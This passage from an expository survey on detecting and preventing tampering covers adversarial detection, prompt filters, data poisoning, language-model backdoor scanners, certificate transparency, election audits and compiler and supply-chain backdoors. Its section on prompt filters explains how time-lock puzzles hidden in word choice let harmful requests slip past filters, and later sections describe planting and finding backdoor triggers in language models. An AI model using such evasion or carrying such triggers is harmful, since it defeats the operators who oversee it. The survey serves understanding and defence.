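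Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a company's program reads digits from scanned invoices, each scan consisting of 1,000 black or white pixels. The program reads every unaltered scan correctly. If an attacker changes up to ten pixels, it either still reads the digit correctly or rejects the scan. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects a scan and is right whenever an attacker has changed up to five pixels:

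1. Run the detector on the scan. If it reads a digit, accept the reading.
2. If it rejects the scan, search all the scans that differ from this one by up to five pixels until the detector accepts one.
3. Use the digit that the detector reads from that scan.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered scan is within five pixels and the detector accepts it. Any other scan the search finds differs from the unaltered one by at most ten pixels (five plus five), so if the detector accepts it, the reading is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect ten errors can correct five.

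The search can take months. About 8 trillion scans lie within five pixels of a given one, so checking them all at a million per second would take about three months. The proof disregards running time, so a fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier does. Tramèr doubted that this matters much in practice, because resistance to attack seemed to be limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power.

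Conversely, a classifier that withstands five changed pixels can be turned into a detector that withstands ten by a similar construction. The detector rejects any scan for which changing five or fewer pixels could change the classifier's label, but it may also reject some unaltered scans.

Tramèr used the result to check published claims. Twelve of the 14 detectors he examined implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. For example, one detector reportedly handled 75% of pictures correctly under alterations of size 2.9, which implies a classifier that is right 75% of the time at size 1.45. The best known classifier was right 30% of the time. Either the detector's designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough, or their tests had used weak attacks. Most of the 14 evaluations did not include attacks adapted to the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

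The argument requires a measure of distance under which two small changes, made one after the other, never move an input farther than the sum of their sizes. It therefore doesn't cover attacks that put a sticker on an object, if the defender measures them by the sticker's size.

### Rejecting an input or answering it correctly

A defender can detect a manipulated input and reject it, or mitigate the attack by answering correctly without needing to detect it. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that, when attackers and defenders both have limited resources, detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks such as writing text, where an input can have many correct answers.

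A defender who can mitigate an attack on a classifier can also detect it by comparing the mitigated answer with the model's. If the mitigated answer is "reject the loan" and the model's answer is "approve", one of them must be wrong. This comparison doesn't work when a task has many correct answers. Two different summaries of the same document can both be good, so a difference between them doesn't reveal an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible, given several cryptographic assumptions. The mitigation needs far fewer examples than the original training.

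In October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss published a reworked version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* It examines when a single attack can fool every defender with a given amount of computing power. To succeed, the attack must cause many wrong answers without making the defender flag inputs noticeably more or less often than usual. A defence consists of a model, which the attacker may study, and a rule for flagging inputs. It succeeds if, against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, either the model answers mostly correctly or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at an unusual rate.

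Gluch and colleagues proved that every classification task learnable with modest resources has either such an attack or such a defence, provided that the winner has roughly the square of the loser's resources. Ignoring constant factors, a party that can use a trillion elementary operations beats opponents limited to well under a million. Gluch and colleagues regard both outcomes as good news, because defenders either have a defence or know that trying harder with those resources is pointless. But defenders can't tell from the theorem which outcome applies to a particular task.

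The attack succeeds in one example, where every ordinary input contains its correct label in both plain and encrypted form. A model learns to use the plain copy. The attacker then replaces that copy with a random label, while the encrypted copy still determines the correct answer. With two possible labels, the model is now wrong half the time, and nobody without the decryption key can tell that the copies don't match.

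The guarantees are weak, however. With one choice of parameters, the attack makes defenders wrong on at least 21% of its inputs and changes their flagging rate by at most two percentage points. The alternative is a defence that either gets at most 54% of an attacker's inputs wrong or flags them at a rate that differs from normal by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the defence normally flags half of all inputs, detecting a 0.1-point difference takes about 2.7 million inputs when the rates of false alarms and missed attacks are both 5%.

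For generative tasks, the result fails when the winner's advantage is somewhat less than quadratic. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which every correct answer must continue a long calculation. If the question has reached step 1,000,000, the answer must reach at least step 1,001,000. An attacker can feed a published model's answers back to it as new questions until the model fails, then ask an encrypted question at that level. The defender can't tell how far an encrypted calculation has got, so no flagging rule helps.

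But a defender can answer the question by doing more work after receiving it. Special encryption lets the defender continue the calculation for about 1,000 more steps without decrypting it. This extra work is only about the square root of the work of training, yet no fixed model trained with the same amount of work can succeed without it. The task therefore has neither an attack that beats every defender nor a fixed defence that beats every attacker.

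The task is artificial, and experiments on real models have given mixed results on how much such extra work helps. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, in which models that reason before answering often resisted attacks better when given more time. They also cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra computation on each input. None of the defences tested did better than fixed ones once attackers adapted. It remains unknown whether every generative task has either an attack or a defence when the winner has a quadratic advantage.

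### Prompt filters

Companies that offer large language models often use a separate program to block harmful requests before they reach the model. This filter is usually much smaller than the model, because it has to check every prompt with little computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models have no effective filter that runs much faster than the model itself.

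The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but require a long series of computing steps to solve. Suppose the filter has a tenth of a second for each prompt, while the model can compute for a minute. If an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes 30 seconds to solve, the model can read the request but the filter can't. The attacker also encodes the puzzle in the prompt's choice of words, so the prompt looks innocent. This works only if innocent prompts vary widely. If customers only sent ten different questions, the filter could reject everything else.

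A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too. But Ball and colleagues point out that the company would have to make sure the filter was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. They also prove that more computing power doesn't help the filter if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, as a backdoored model might.

Filtering a model's answers can also fail. For any language model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's answers. This matters when harm is hard to judge, such as when a business plan subtly recommends excluding certain clients. A filter can still block answers that are easy to recognise as harmful.

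Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way. They show that some models defeat every fast filter, but they don't show that existing models do. A filter may still stop most people who state a harmful request plainly. The theorem also doesn't apply to a monitor that can observe the model's internal computations. But it does mean that a company can't prove its service safe just by testing a filter on known attacks.

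### Poisoned training data

Attackers who can't alter a model directly may poison its training data, which can lower the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor. For example, they could add a small coloured square to some pictures of military jets and label them "airliner". A model trained on these pictures may mistake any military jet with such a square for an airliner. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that such attacks can succeed nearly 98% of the time after changing only 0.1% of the data.

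Data poisoning that works can also be detected, according to a proof that holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. To change what a model learns, the attacker has to introduce a statistical difference between the poisoned and the clean data, and a test can look for this difference. The proof assumes that the data source was clean at some earlier time, which gives the defender something to compare with, and it guarantees only that the test does better than guessing. In experiments the test did much better than guessing, with error rates close to those of the best existing method on two image datasets.

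This is consistent with undetectable backdoors, because the dishonest firm in Goldwasser and colleagues' examples can leave the training data unchanged and either add the signature check after training or tamper with the random numbers. The bank may also be unable to use a test for poisoned data if it receives only the finished classifier.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

Finding a backdoor is harder in a language model than in a classifier. A program that labels reviews as positive or negative has only two possible outputs, so a scanner can search for a phrase that forces one or the other. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses of a language model grows exponentially with their length. With 50,000 words and word fragments to choose from at each step, there are about 10^47 possible ten-step responses, and the person running the scanner doesn't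 know which one the attacker chose.

A scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gets around this by looking for the trigger, the phrase that activates the backdoor, without needing information about what the backdoor does. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat some of this material and picks out suspicious fragments. It then ranks them by signs that they act as a trigger, such as drawing most of the model's attention or making its response almost completely predictable. Incomplete triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

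*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner with a 20% rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms (0.8^13). If the rate were 1% and someone scanned a public library of 100,000 models, 30 of them backdoored, the scanner would flag about 26 of the 30, along with about 1,000 clean models.

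Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It is less reliable at finding a trigger that makes the model write insecure code, because the code differs each time. It also might not find a signature backdoor, because a firm that adds the signature check directly doesn't need poisoned examples for the model to memorise, and an incomplete signature doesn't activate the backdoor.

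Other methods give the defender partial information. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases similar to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger from the harmful behaviour, which they assumed the defender already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

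Detection is much easier once the defender knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after certain phrases. Patterns inside the models distinguished prompts with these phrases from other prompts almost perfectly. This could help a company that has discovered one attack recognise later uses of the same backdoor.

### Malicious files and hidden backdoors in practice

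Attackers have already used shared models to spread ordinary malware. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file or uses the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a system that runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer, such as opening network connections. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models from three public platforms and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. One of them gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times when they found it.

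Four existing scanners, which look for suspicious code without running it, caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. An earlier system did run the models, but 84% of those it flagged were harmless, because it lacked the context to tell malicious requests to the operating system from ordinary ones. Ali and Case's system traces each action to the model operation that caused it, and raised no false alarms on a separate test collection. It misses code that doesn't run during the test, so an attacker could try to make the code wait for a particular input.

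This kind of monitoring doesn't reveal a backdoor in the weights. When the bank's classifier approves a doctored application, it does nothing unusual to the computer, because it only outputs an answer, as it does for every application.

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 on a larger attack, in which someone plants a dormant instruction in widely used AI agents and later triggers it to cause destruction on many systems at once. Researchers have demonstrated the separate steps, mostly in laboratories, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole attack. The damage would also depend on what the agents are allowed to do. For example, a model on a computer without a network connection can't send stolen data anywhere, whatever its weights contain.

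The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has planted an undetectable backdoor, because a victim might mistake its use for an ordinary error. A bank expects some of its loans to fail, so when an unsuitable applicant defaults, the bank has little reason to suspect that the last few digits on the application triggered the approval.

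## Designing systems so that tampering shows

Designers can sometimes build a system so that an attacker cannot succeed without leaving evidence. They have done this for website certificates, elections, software and encryption keys. The evidence helps only if someone checks it in time and can act on it, which has often been harder than producing the evidence.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank's server proves its identity with a certificate, a file that identifies the website's public key. A certificate authority, a company that browser makers trust, signs the file. Browsers normally accept a certificate for any website from any trusted authority, so an attacker who controls one authority can impersonate almost any site.

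Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012) reports on an investigation commissioned after such an attack on the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issue certificates on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

DigiNotar's daily check of the certificates it had issued against its office records had stopped working. When the check was running again on 19 July, it revealed a mismatch. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, and by the end of the month they thought they had contained the intrusion. But they had missed a certificate for Google's websites, and in August attackers used it to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

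The attack became public on 28 August because a Gmail user asked on a support forum about a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. If the attackers had impersonated another company, this check would not have exposed them.

DigiNotar never found out everything the intruder had done. It kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so a log with no suspicious entries did not prove that the intruder had done nothing. The intruder could also have issued certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, an independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year.

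### Public logs of certificates

The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system that puts the record of issued certificates where an intruder at the authority can't alter it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, describe how it works:

1. The authority submits each new certificate to public logs run by other organisations.
2. The operator of each log returns a signed timestamp, which serves as a receipt.
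3. The website presents these timestamps with its certificate, and browsers can reject a certificate that lacks them.
4. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, read the new entries and look for certificates that the owners didn't request.

An intruder at an authority then has to either publish a false certificate or use one that browsers will reject. But a dishonest log operator could issue a receipt without adding the certificate, or delete the entry later. The logs therefore use hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data they were calculated from.

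Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator calculates a hash of each one, combines the hashes of A and B into a new hash, and does the same for C and D. The operator then combines these two results into a single hash for the whole log, and signs and publishes it. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, which together are called an inclusion proof. Anyone who has C can use them to recalculate the hash of the whole log and compare it with the published one. An inclusion proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes, because doubling the size of the log adds one.

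If the operator later adds three certificates, the log's new hash combines its old hash with a hash of the additions. The operator can then supply the hash of the additions to prove that the first four entries are unchanged.

An operator could still keep two versions of the log, one for the victims and one for everyone else. Each version would pass these checks, and people would notice only if they compared the hashes they had received. The standard doesn't specify how to compare hashes, so Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to trust each log's operator. Many browsers reduce the risk by requiring timestamps from at least two logs.

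### False certificates in plain sight

Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and a false certificate works until someone notices it and acts. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how long this can take. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at this address to look up websites. Fina later said the certificates were for internal tests.

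All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates, but it didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't switched on alerts for all of its own websites, because it received too many. Outsiders discovered the certificates in September 2025, and Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before it responded to a public one. Three of the certificates were still valid when Zhang (2025) made the matter public in *Incident Report*, and one of these was more than three months old.

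Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse. An attacker would also have had to intercept traffic from devices that trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but Chrome's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not. The greater weakness was that most programs that use such lookup services don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs if it had wanted to deceive them.

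### Penalties for certificate authorities

Once someone finds an improper certificate, the authority that issued it has to revoke it. Industry rules allow five days for this, according to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice about certificates that an authority issued in breach of its own policy. Authorities don't always cooperate. The technology news site The Stack reports that Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan issued 12,911 improper certificates in 2024 and then resisted requests to revoke them.

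Browser makers can punish an authority by no longer accepting its certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would do this to Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian authority Netlock because of repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve. The decision applied only to certificates whose earliest log timestamp was after 31 July 2025. Cloudflare notes that Chrome and Mozilla had already stopped trusting new certificates from another authority, Entrust, after November 2024.

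The cut-off date makes the threat more credible. Without it, a browser maker would have to reject all of an authority's certificates at once, which would block many honest websites, so it might hesitate to act. The log's timestamp is a better basis for the cut-off than the date on the certificate, which the authority writes itself and could falsify.

Attribution is easier than for most attacks, because each certificate carries the signature of the authority that issued it. Anyone can check this evidence, as with Asharov and Orlandi's certificates of cheating. However, the signature doesn't identify an intruder who has misused the authority's key. Authorities may improve their security to avoid losing browsers' trust, but that risk won't deter an outsider who doesn't care whether the authority survives.

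### Elections that don't depend on trusting software

Voting machines are difficult to check because their programs are complex and votes are secret. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed requiring that voting systems be software independent, which means that an unnoticed change or error in the software can't cause an undetectable change in an election's outcome. This requirement doesn't involve proving the programs correct.

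A touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records fails this test. If its program records a vote for the wrong candidate, there is nothing to compare the record with. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes, because people can count the same ballots by hand. *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) summarises the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Testing machines in advance is less reliable, because someone could signal to a malicious program that it is being tested.

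Rivest also defines a strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. Paper ballots make this possible if they are intact. If officials cannot correct the result, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the election could succeed by having the tampering detected.

### How many ballots to check

Counting every ballot by hand is expensive, and a random sample is usually enough. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain a method called a risk-limiting audit. Auditors draw ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't find it, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported winner actually lost.

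The most efficient version compares each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. The number of ballots needed depends on the diluted margin *m*, which is the winner's lead over the runner-up divided by the number of ballots cast. At a risk limit of 10%, if the auditors find no discrepancies, they can stop after

n = 4.8/m

ballots. Suppose 10,000 people voted, and the machines counted 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The diluted margin is 5%, so the auditors need 96 ballots.

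A rough calculation shows why 96 ballots are enough. Counting a ballot for the runner-up as a vote for the winner changes the lead by two, so it would take at least 250 such errors, or 2.5% of all ballots, to erase a lead of 500 votes. The chance that 96 random draws miss all of them is 0.975^96, or about 9%. If the errors were smaller, such as blank ballots counted for the winner, there would have to be more of them, and the auditors would be more likely to find one.

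Discrepancies make the sample larger. In this example, if the machine counted a ballot for the winner but the ballot contains no valid vote, the sample grows by 28 ballots. If that ballot instead contains a vote for the runner-up, the sample grows by 140.

Some voting systems don't keep a record of each ballot that auditors can compare with the sample. Auditors can then use the sample like an opinion poll, but they have to check many more ballots. The table assumes a two-candidate contest in which every ballot is valid, with a risk limit of 10%.

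| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots when comparing each with its record | Average number when using the sample as a poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 24 | 120 |
| 55% | 10% | 48 | 480 |
| 52% | 4% | 120 | 3,860 |

The total number of voters hardly affects how many ballots an audit must check. In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, of a Senate race with about 10 million ballots. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) puts the winner's lead at nearly 1.2 million votes. That is a diluted margin of about 12%, for which Lindeman and Stark's rule would require checking only 40 ballots.

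The selection has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew which ballots the auditors would check could tamper only with the others. Ten employees in Pennsylvania therefore rolled ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number that determined the sample, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Pennsylvania compares whole batches of ballots with the machine totals, which usually requires more counting than checking single ballots. Lindeman and Stark note that 100 single ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

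An audit of paper ballots will confirm the wrong winner if someone has replaced ballots in storage, much as DigiNotar's altered logs could have misled investigators. Officials therefore have to establish separately that nobody has added, removed or changed ballots.

### Voters who don't check their ballots

In some American states, voters make their choices on the touch screen of a ballot-marking device, which prints the ballot. Tampered software could print a different choice from the one the voter made. An audit can't detect this, because the paper itself is wrong.

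Georgia uses such machines. They print the voter's choices in words and as a QR code, which the scanner counts but people can't read. In the audit of the May 2026 primary, workers checked the words against the totals (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*), so they could have found a code that contradicted the words. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports 204 discrepancies among 4.2 million ballots in the November election. This is good evidence that the scanners counted the ballots correctly, but not that the ballots showed what the voters chose.

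Only voters can check whether the machine printed the choices they made. In 2020, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether they do, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* They set up a mock polling place in two Michigan libraries and asked 241 people to try a new kind of voting machine. The machines changed one contest on every printed ballot. Among participants given no special instructions, 40% looked over the printout and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

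Spoken reminders to check the printout raised the reporting rate to 14% on average. When participants also had a written list of candidates to vote for and followed it, 73% reported the change. Few real voters bring such a list. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), a study of a malicious kiosk for online voting, similarly found that 10% of participants reported the kiosk's behaviour without a security briefing and 47% after one.

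People can spot changes to their printed ballots if they check them carefully. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), participants who were required to compare their printouts with a list made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. The difficulty is getting voters to make this comparison in a real election.

Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many complaints a fraud would cause. Suppose the true margin is 1% and each polling place has 1,000 voters, so the attacker must overcome a lead of ten votes at each one. Altering five ballots per polling place is enough if nobody corrects them. If voters correct 20% of altered ballots, the attacker must alter 6.25 on average, causing 1.25 complaints. If they correct 80%, the attacker must alter 25, and 20 voters complain. At the 6.6% rate from the libraries, there would be about one complaint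 for every three polling places, and officials would probably assume the voter had made a mistake.

Even a voter who notices the change can't prove it, because nobody else saw which name the voter touched. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that this makes such complaints nearly useless. Officials can't tell whether the machine was hacked or the voter is mistaken or lying. If they cancelled elections over unproven complaints, anyone could sabotage an election by complaining. Even if they believed the complaints, they could give those voters new ballots but couldn't correct the ballots of voters who hadn't noticed.

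Rivest had counted these machines as software independent, assuming that enough voters would check, and suggested more voter education if they didn't. Appel and colleagues instead require that a wrong outcome always produce evidence the public can examine, which they call contestability. They also require defensibility, meaning that officials can prove that a correct outcome is correct. They conclude that voters who can mark a ballot with a pen should do so. Voter education could still make fraud riskier, since many complaints about similar errors would justify an investigation, but officials still couldn't determine from the complaints who had won.

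### A compiler that hides its own tampering

People often read a program's source code, the text that programmers write, to learn what the program does. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed that this may not be enough, because someone can tamper with the compiler that turns the source code into a runnable program.

Thompson's altered compiler contained two additions. One inserted a backdoor when the compiler compiled the program that checks passwords. The other inserted both additions again when it compiled a new version of the compiler. An attacker can then remove both from the compiler's source code, so that people reading the code will find nothing wrong even though compiling it with the altered compiler will produce another altered one. thaliaarchi recounts in *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes, that Thompson tried this inside his company,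 and that colleagues found it because a mistake made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a check that doesn't rely on such mistakes. Suppose a company suspects its compiler, Alpha, but has Alpha's source code and an unrelated compiler, Beta.

1. The company compiles Alpha's source code with Beta. The result is a new compiler, Gamma.
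2. It compiles Alpha's source code again, this time with Gamma.
3. It compares the result with Alpha, bit by bit.

Gamma's machine code will differ from Alpha's because Beta translates code in its own way. But Gamma should behave as Alpha's source code specifies, and so should Alpha if no one has tampered with it. Both should therefore produce exactly the same program from the same source code. If Alpha contains Thompson's additions, the two programs won't match, because the one Gamma produces will lack them.

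The check works even if Beta has faults or backdoors, as long as none of them reacts to Alpha's source code in the same way. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to tamper with every compiler the company might choose as Beta. A match shows that Alpha corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code to make sure it is harmless.

### Reproducible builds and the XZ backdoor

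Most people download programs that someone else has compiled. An intruder on the developer's build server could add malicious code to the program without changing the published source. Reproducible builds make this detectable. If the same source code and tools always produce an identical program, several organisations can compile it independently and compare the results. Developers first have to remove accidental differences, such as the time of compilation, which many programs store. The organisations will still miss the tampering if they all use the same altered compiler.

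In 2024, an attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, got around this kind of check. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Jia Tan then put a backdoor into two official releases. On certain systems, it let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Like the signature backdoor in the bank's loan classifier, it did not respond to anyone without the key.

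The malicious code was disguised as test data in the project's public files, and the script that activated it appeared only in the packages prepared for release. Two organisations that compiled the same package would have produced the same compromised program, so comparing their results would not have exposed the tampering. Checking the package against the public files would have revealed the extra script, but release packages often contained automatically generated files that were not in the public files, so the difference might not have seemed suspicious.

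Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance. While testing a database, Freund noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. Freund might not have investigated if the backdoor had been faster. Freund traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first compromised release. Most of the affected Linux versions were still test editions, so their developers could withdraw the software before it reached most servers.

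### Encryption keys that reveal eavesdropping

Quantum key distribution lets users detect eavesdropping on an encryption key. In the best-known method, Alice sends Bob single particles of light. She encodes each bit of the key in the direction the light vibrates, choosing at random between an upright and a diagonal setting. Bob also picks a setting at random for each measurement. Afterwards they tell each other their settings, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which the settings matched.

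An eavesdropper who measures the particles has to guess the settings too. A wrong guess, which happens half the time, disturbs the particle and gives Bob a random bit. Half of those bits are wrong, so 25% of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree. If they compare 50 of them, the chance of finding no error is 0.75^50, or less than one in a million.

Real equipment also makes errors, and an eavesdropper who measures only 4% of the particles adds one percentage point to the error rate. Alice and Bob therefore treat every error as possible eavesdropping. If there are few errors, they turn the remaining bits into a shorter key about which an eavesdropper knows almost nothing. If there are many, they discard the key. Detection is enough here because it happens before they use the key to send anything secret. An eavesdropper can still stop them from communicating by disturbing every attempt.

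The US National Security Agency nevertheless advises against quantum key distribution for the government systems it oversees, and British, French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies also prefer post-quantum cryptography. Quantum key distribution needs special equipment, while post-quantum methods run as software on existing machines. Light fades in a fibre, so long connections usually need relay stations, and anyone who controls a relay can read the key. Alice and Bob also have to prove their identities in some other way, since an impostor could otherwise agree on a separate key with each of them. They can do this with a secret they already share or with a digital signature that resists quantum computers.

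The physical principle also doesn't guarantee that a particular device works as intended. In 2010, researchers showed that they could use a bright laser to control the light detectors in two commercial systems. An eavesdropper could do this to learn the key without causing the errors that Alice and Bob look for.

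## Defending without detecting the attack

A company that can't rely on detecting attacks can still protect itself by removing the opportunity to attack, resetting its systems on a schedule in case somebody has broken in, or processing every input in a way that makes manipulation useless. These methods work even if nobody notices the attack, but each protects against only some attacks, and some are expensive.

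### Encryption and memory-safe software

Encryption protects the customer file even if an eavesdropper copies it without leaving a trace. It also protects the data on a stolen disk or backup. It does much less against an intruder on the running server, because the billing program has to decrypt customer records to use them, and an intruder who takes over that program can read them too.

Attackers often take over programs through memory errors. Suppose a program written in C reserves space for 100 characters and receives 200. It may write the extra characters over neighbouring memory, and an attacker can choose them so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such errors. Its compiler rejects many dangerous programs, and a compiled program stops if it tries to write outside the reserved space.

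Google has used Rust for much of the new code in Android, its operating system for phones. According to Google (2024), memory errors fell from 76% of Android's known vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their number also fell. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025. By then, Android contained about five million lines of Rust, and its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in that code, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

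The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had less time to find errors in the newer code. But even if another 50 errors were undiscovered, the rate would be about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

New code in Rust may even take less work to produce. Vander Stoep found that changes to Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than changes to C++ code. Developers also had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These figures come from changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but Google didn't assign the languages at random, so the tasks may have differed.

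Replacing old code takes much more work. A phone's modem runs tens of megabytes of mostly proprietary code, and Jacobs's *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* calls a full rewrite unrealistic in the near term. Google replaced only the part that interprets responses from the internet's address system, which attackers can easily send to a phone. The replacement added about 371 kilobytes. An attacker can still look for memory errors in the rest of the modem's code.

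Rust's protection also depends on the underlying code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers are responsible for some of the checks. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several errors that a Microsoft team found with an AI tool in the library that most Rust programs use. Some of these errors could affect programs whose own code had no unsafe sections. No programming language can prevent an attacker from logging in with a stolen password, either.

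### Narrow access rights

The program that pays suppliers doesn't need to read the customer file. If the company denies it access, an intruder who takes over the program can't use it to read the file, whether or not anyone notices the intrusion. Google recommends such limits even for trusted staff, since people make mistakes and fall for fraudulent emails.

Lampson objects that fine-grained access rules become unmanageable. With 500 employees and 200 folders and programs, a company has 100,000 separate permissions to decide on, and has to revise them whenever someone changes jobs. If it sorts the employees into ten roles, it has only 2,000 to decide on, but some people will get more access than they need. Lampson says setting up security is so complicated that people hardly ever do it right.

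It is also hard to tell what a permission allows, because one that looks narrow can amount to control of the whole machine. *Other Solutions to the Root Problem*, from the documentation for the FreeBSD operating system, gives the example of a backup program that is allowed to read every file. Some of those files contain secret keys, so anyone who controls the program can use those keys to take over other accounts.

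*The Slow Evolution of Permissions Improvements* (Seltzer, 2006) describes Fedora Core 2, a version of Linux. When administrators turned on its fine-grained rules and locked the system down as experts advised, it became too complex to be practical, and too many things stopped working. The case is old, and newer tools may manage such rules better. A company can also reduce the work by writing narrow rules only for its most valuable data, such as the customer file, and using broad roles for everything else.

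### Resetting the system on a schedule

If the company reinstalls its server from a clean copy every night, it throws out even an intruder nobody has noticed. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses the game that Farhang and Grossklags later extended with times for protection, detection and reaction. In the original game, the attacker or the defender can take control at any time by making a move, but each move lowers that player's score, and neither can see who has control without moving.

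Suppose the defender resets the system every *d* days and the attacker breaks in every *a* days, where *a* is at least *d*. Neither knows when the other will move. The attacker's share of the time follows in three steps:

1. The attacker breaks in during a given interval between resets with probability *d*/*a*.
2. The break-in is equally likely to come at any moment in the interval, so the attacker then keeps control for *d*/2 days on average.
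3. The attacker therefore has control for an average of (*d*/*a*) × (*d*/2) days per interval. Dividing by the length of the interval, *d*, gives *d*/(2*a*).

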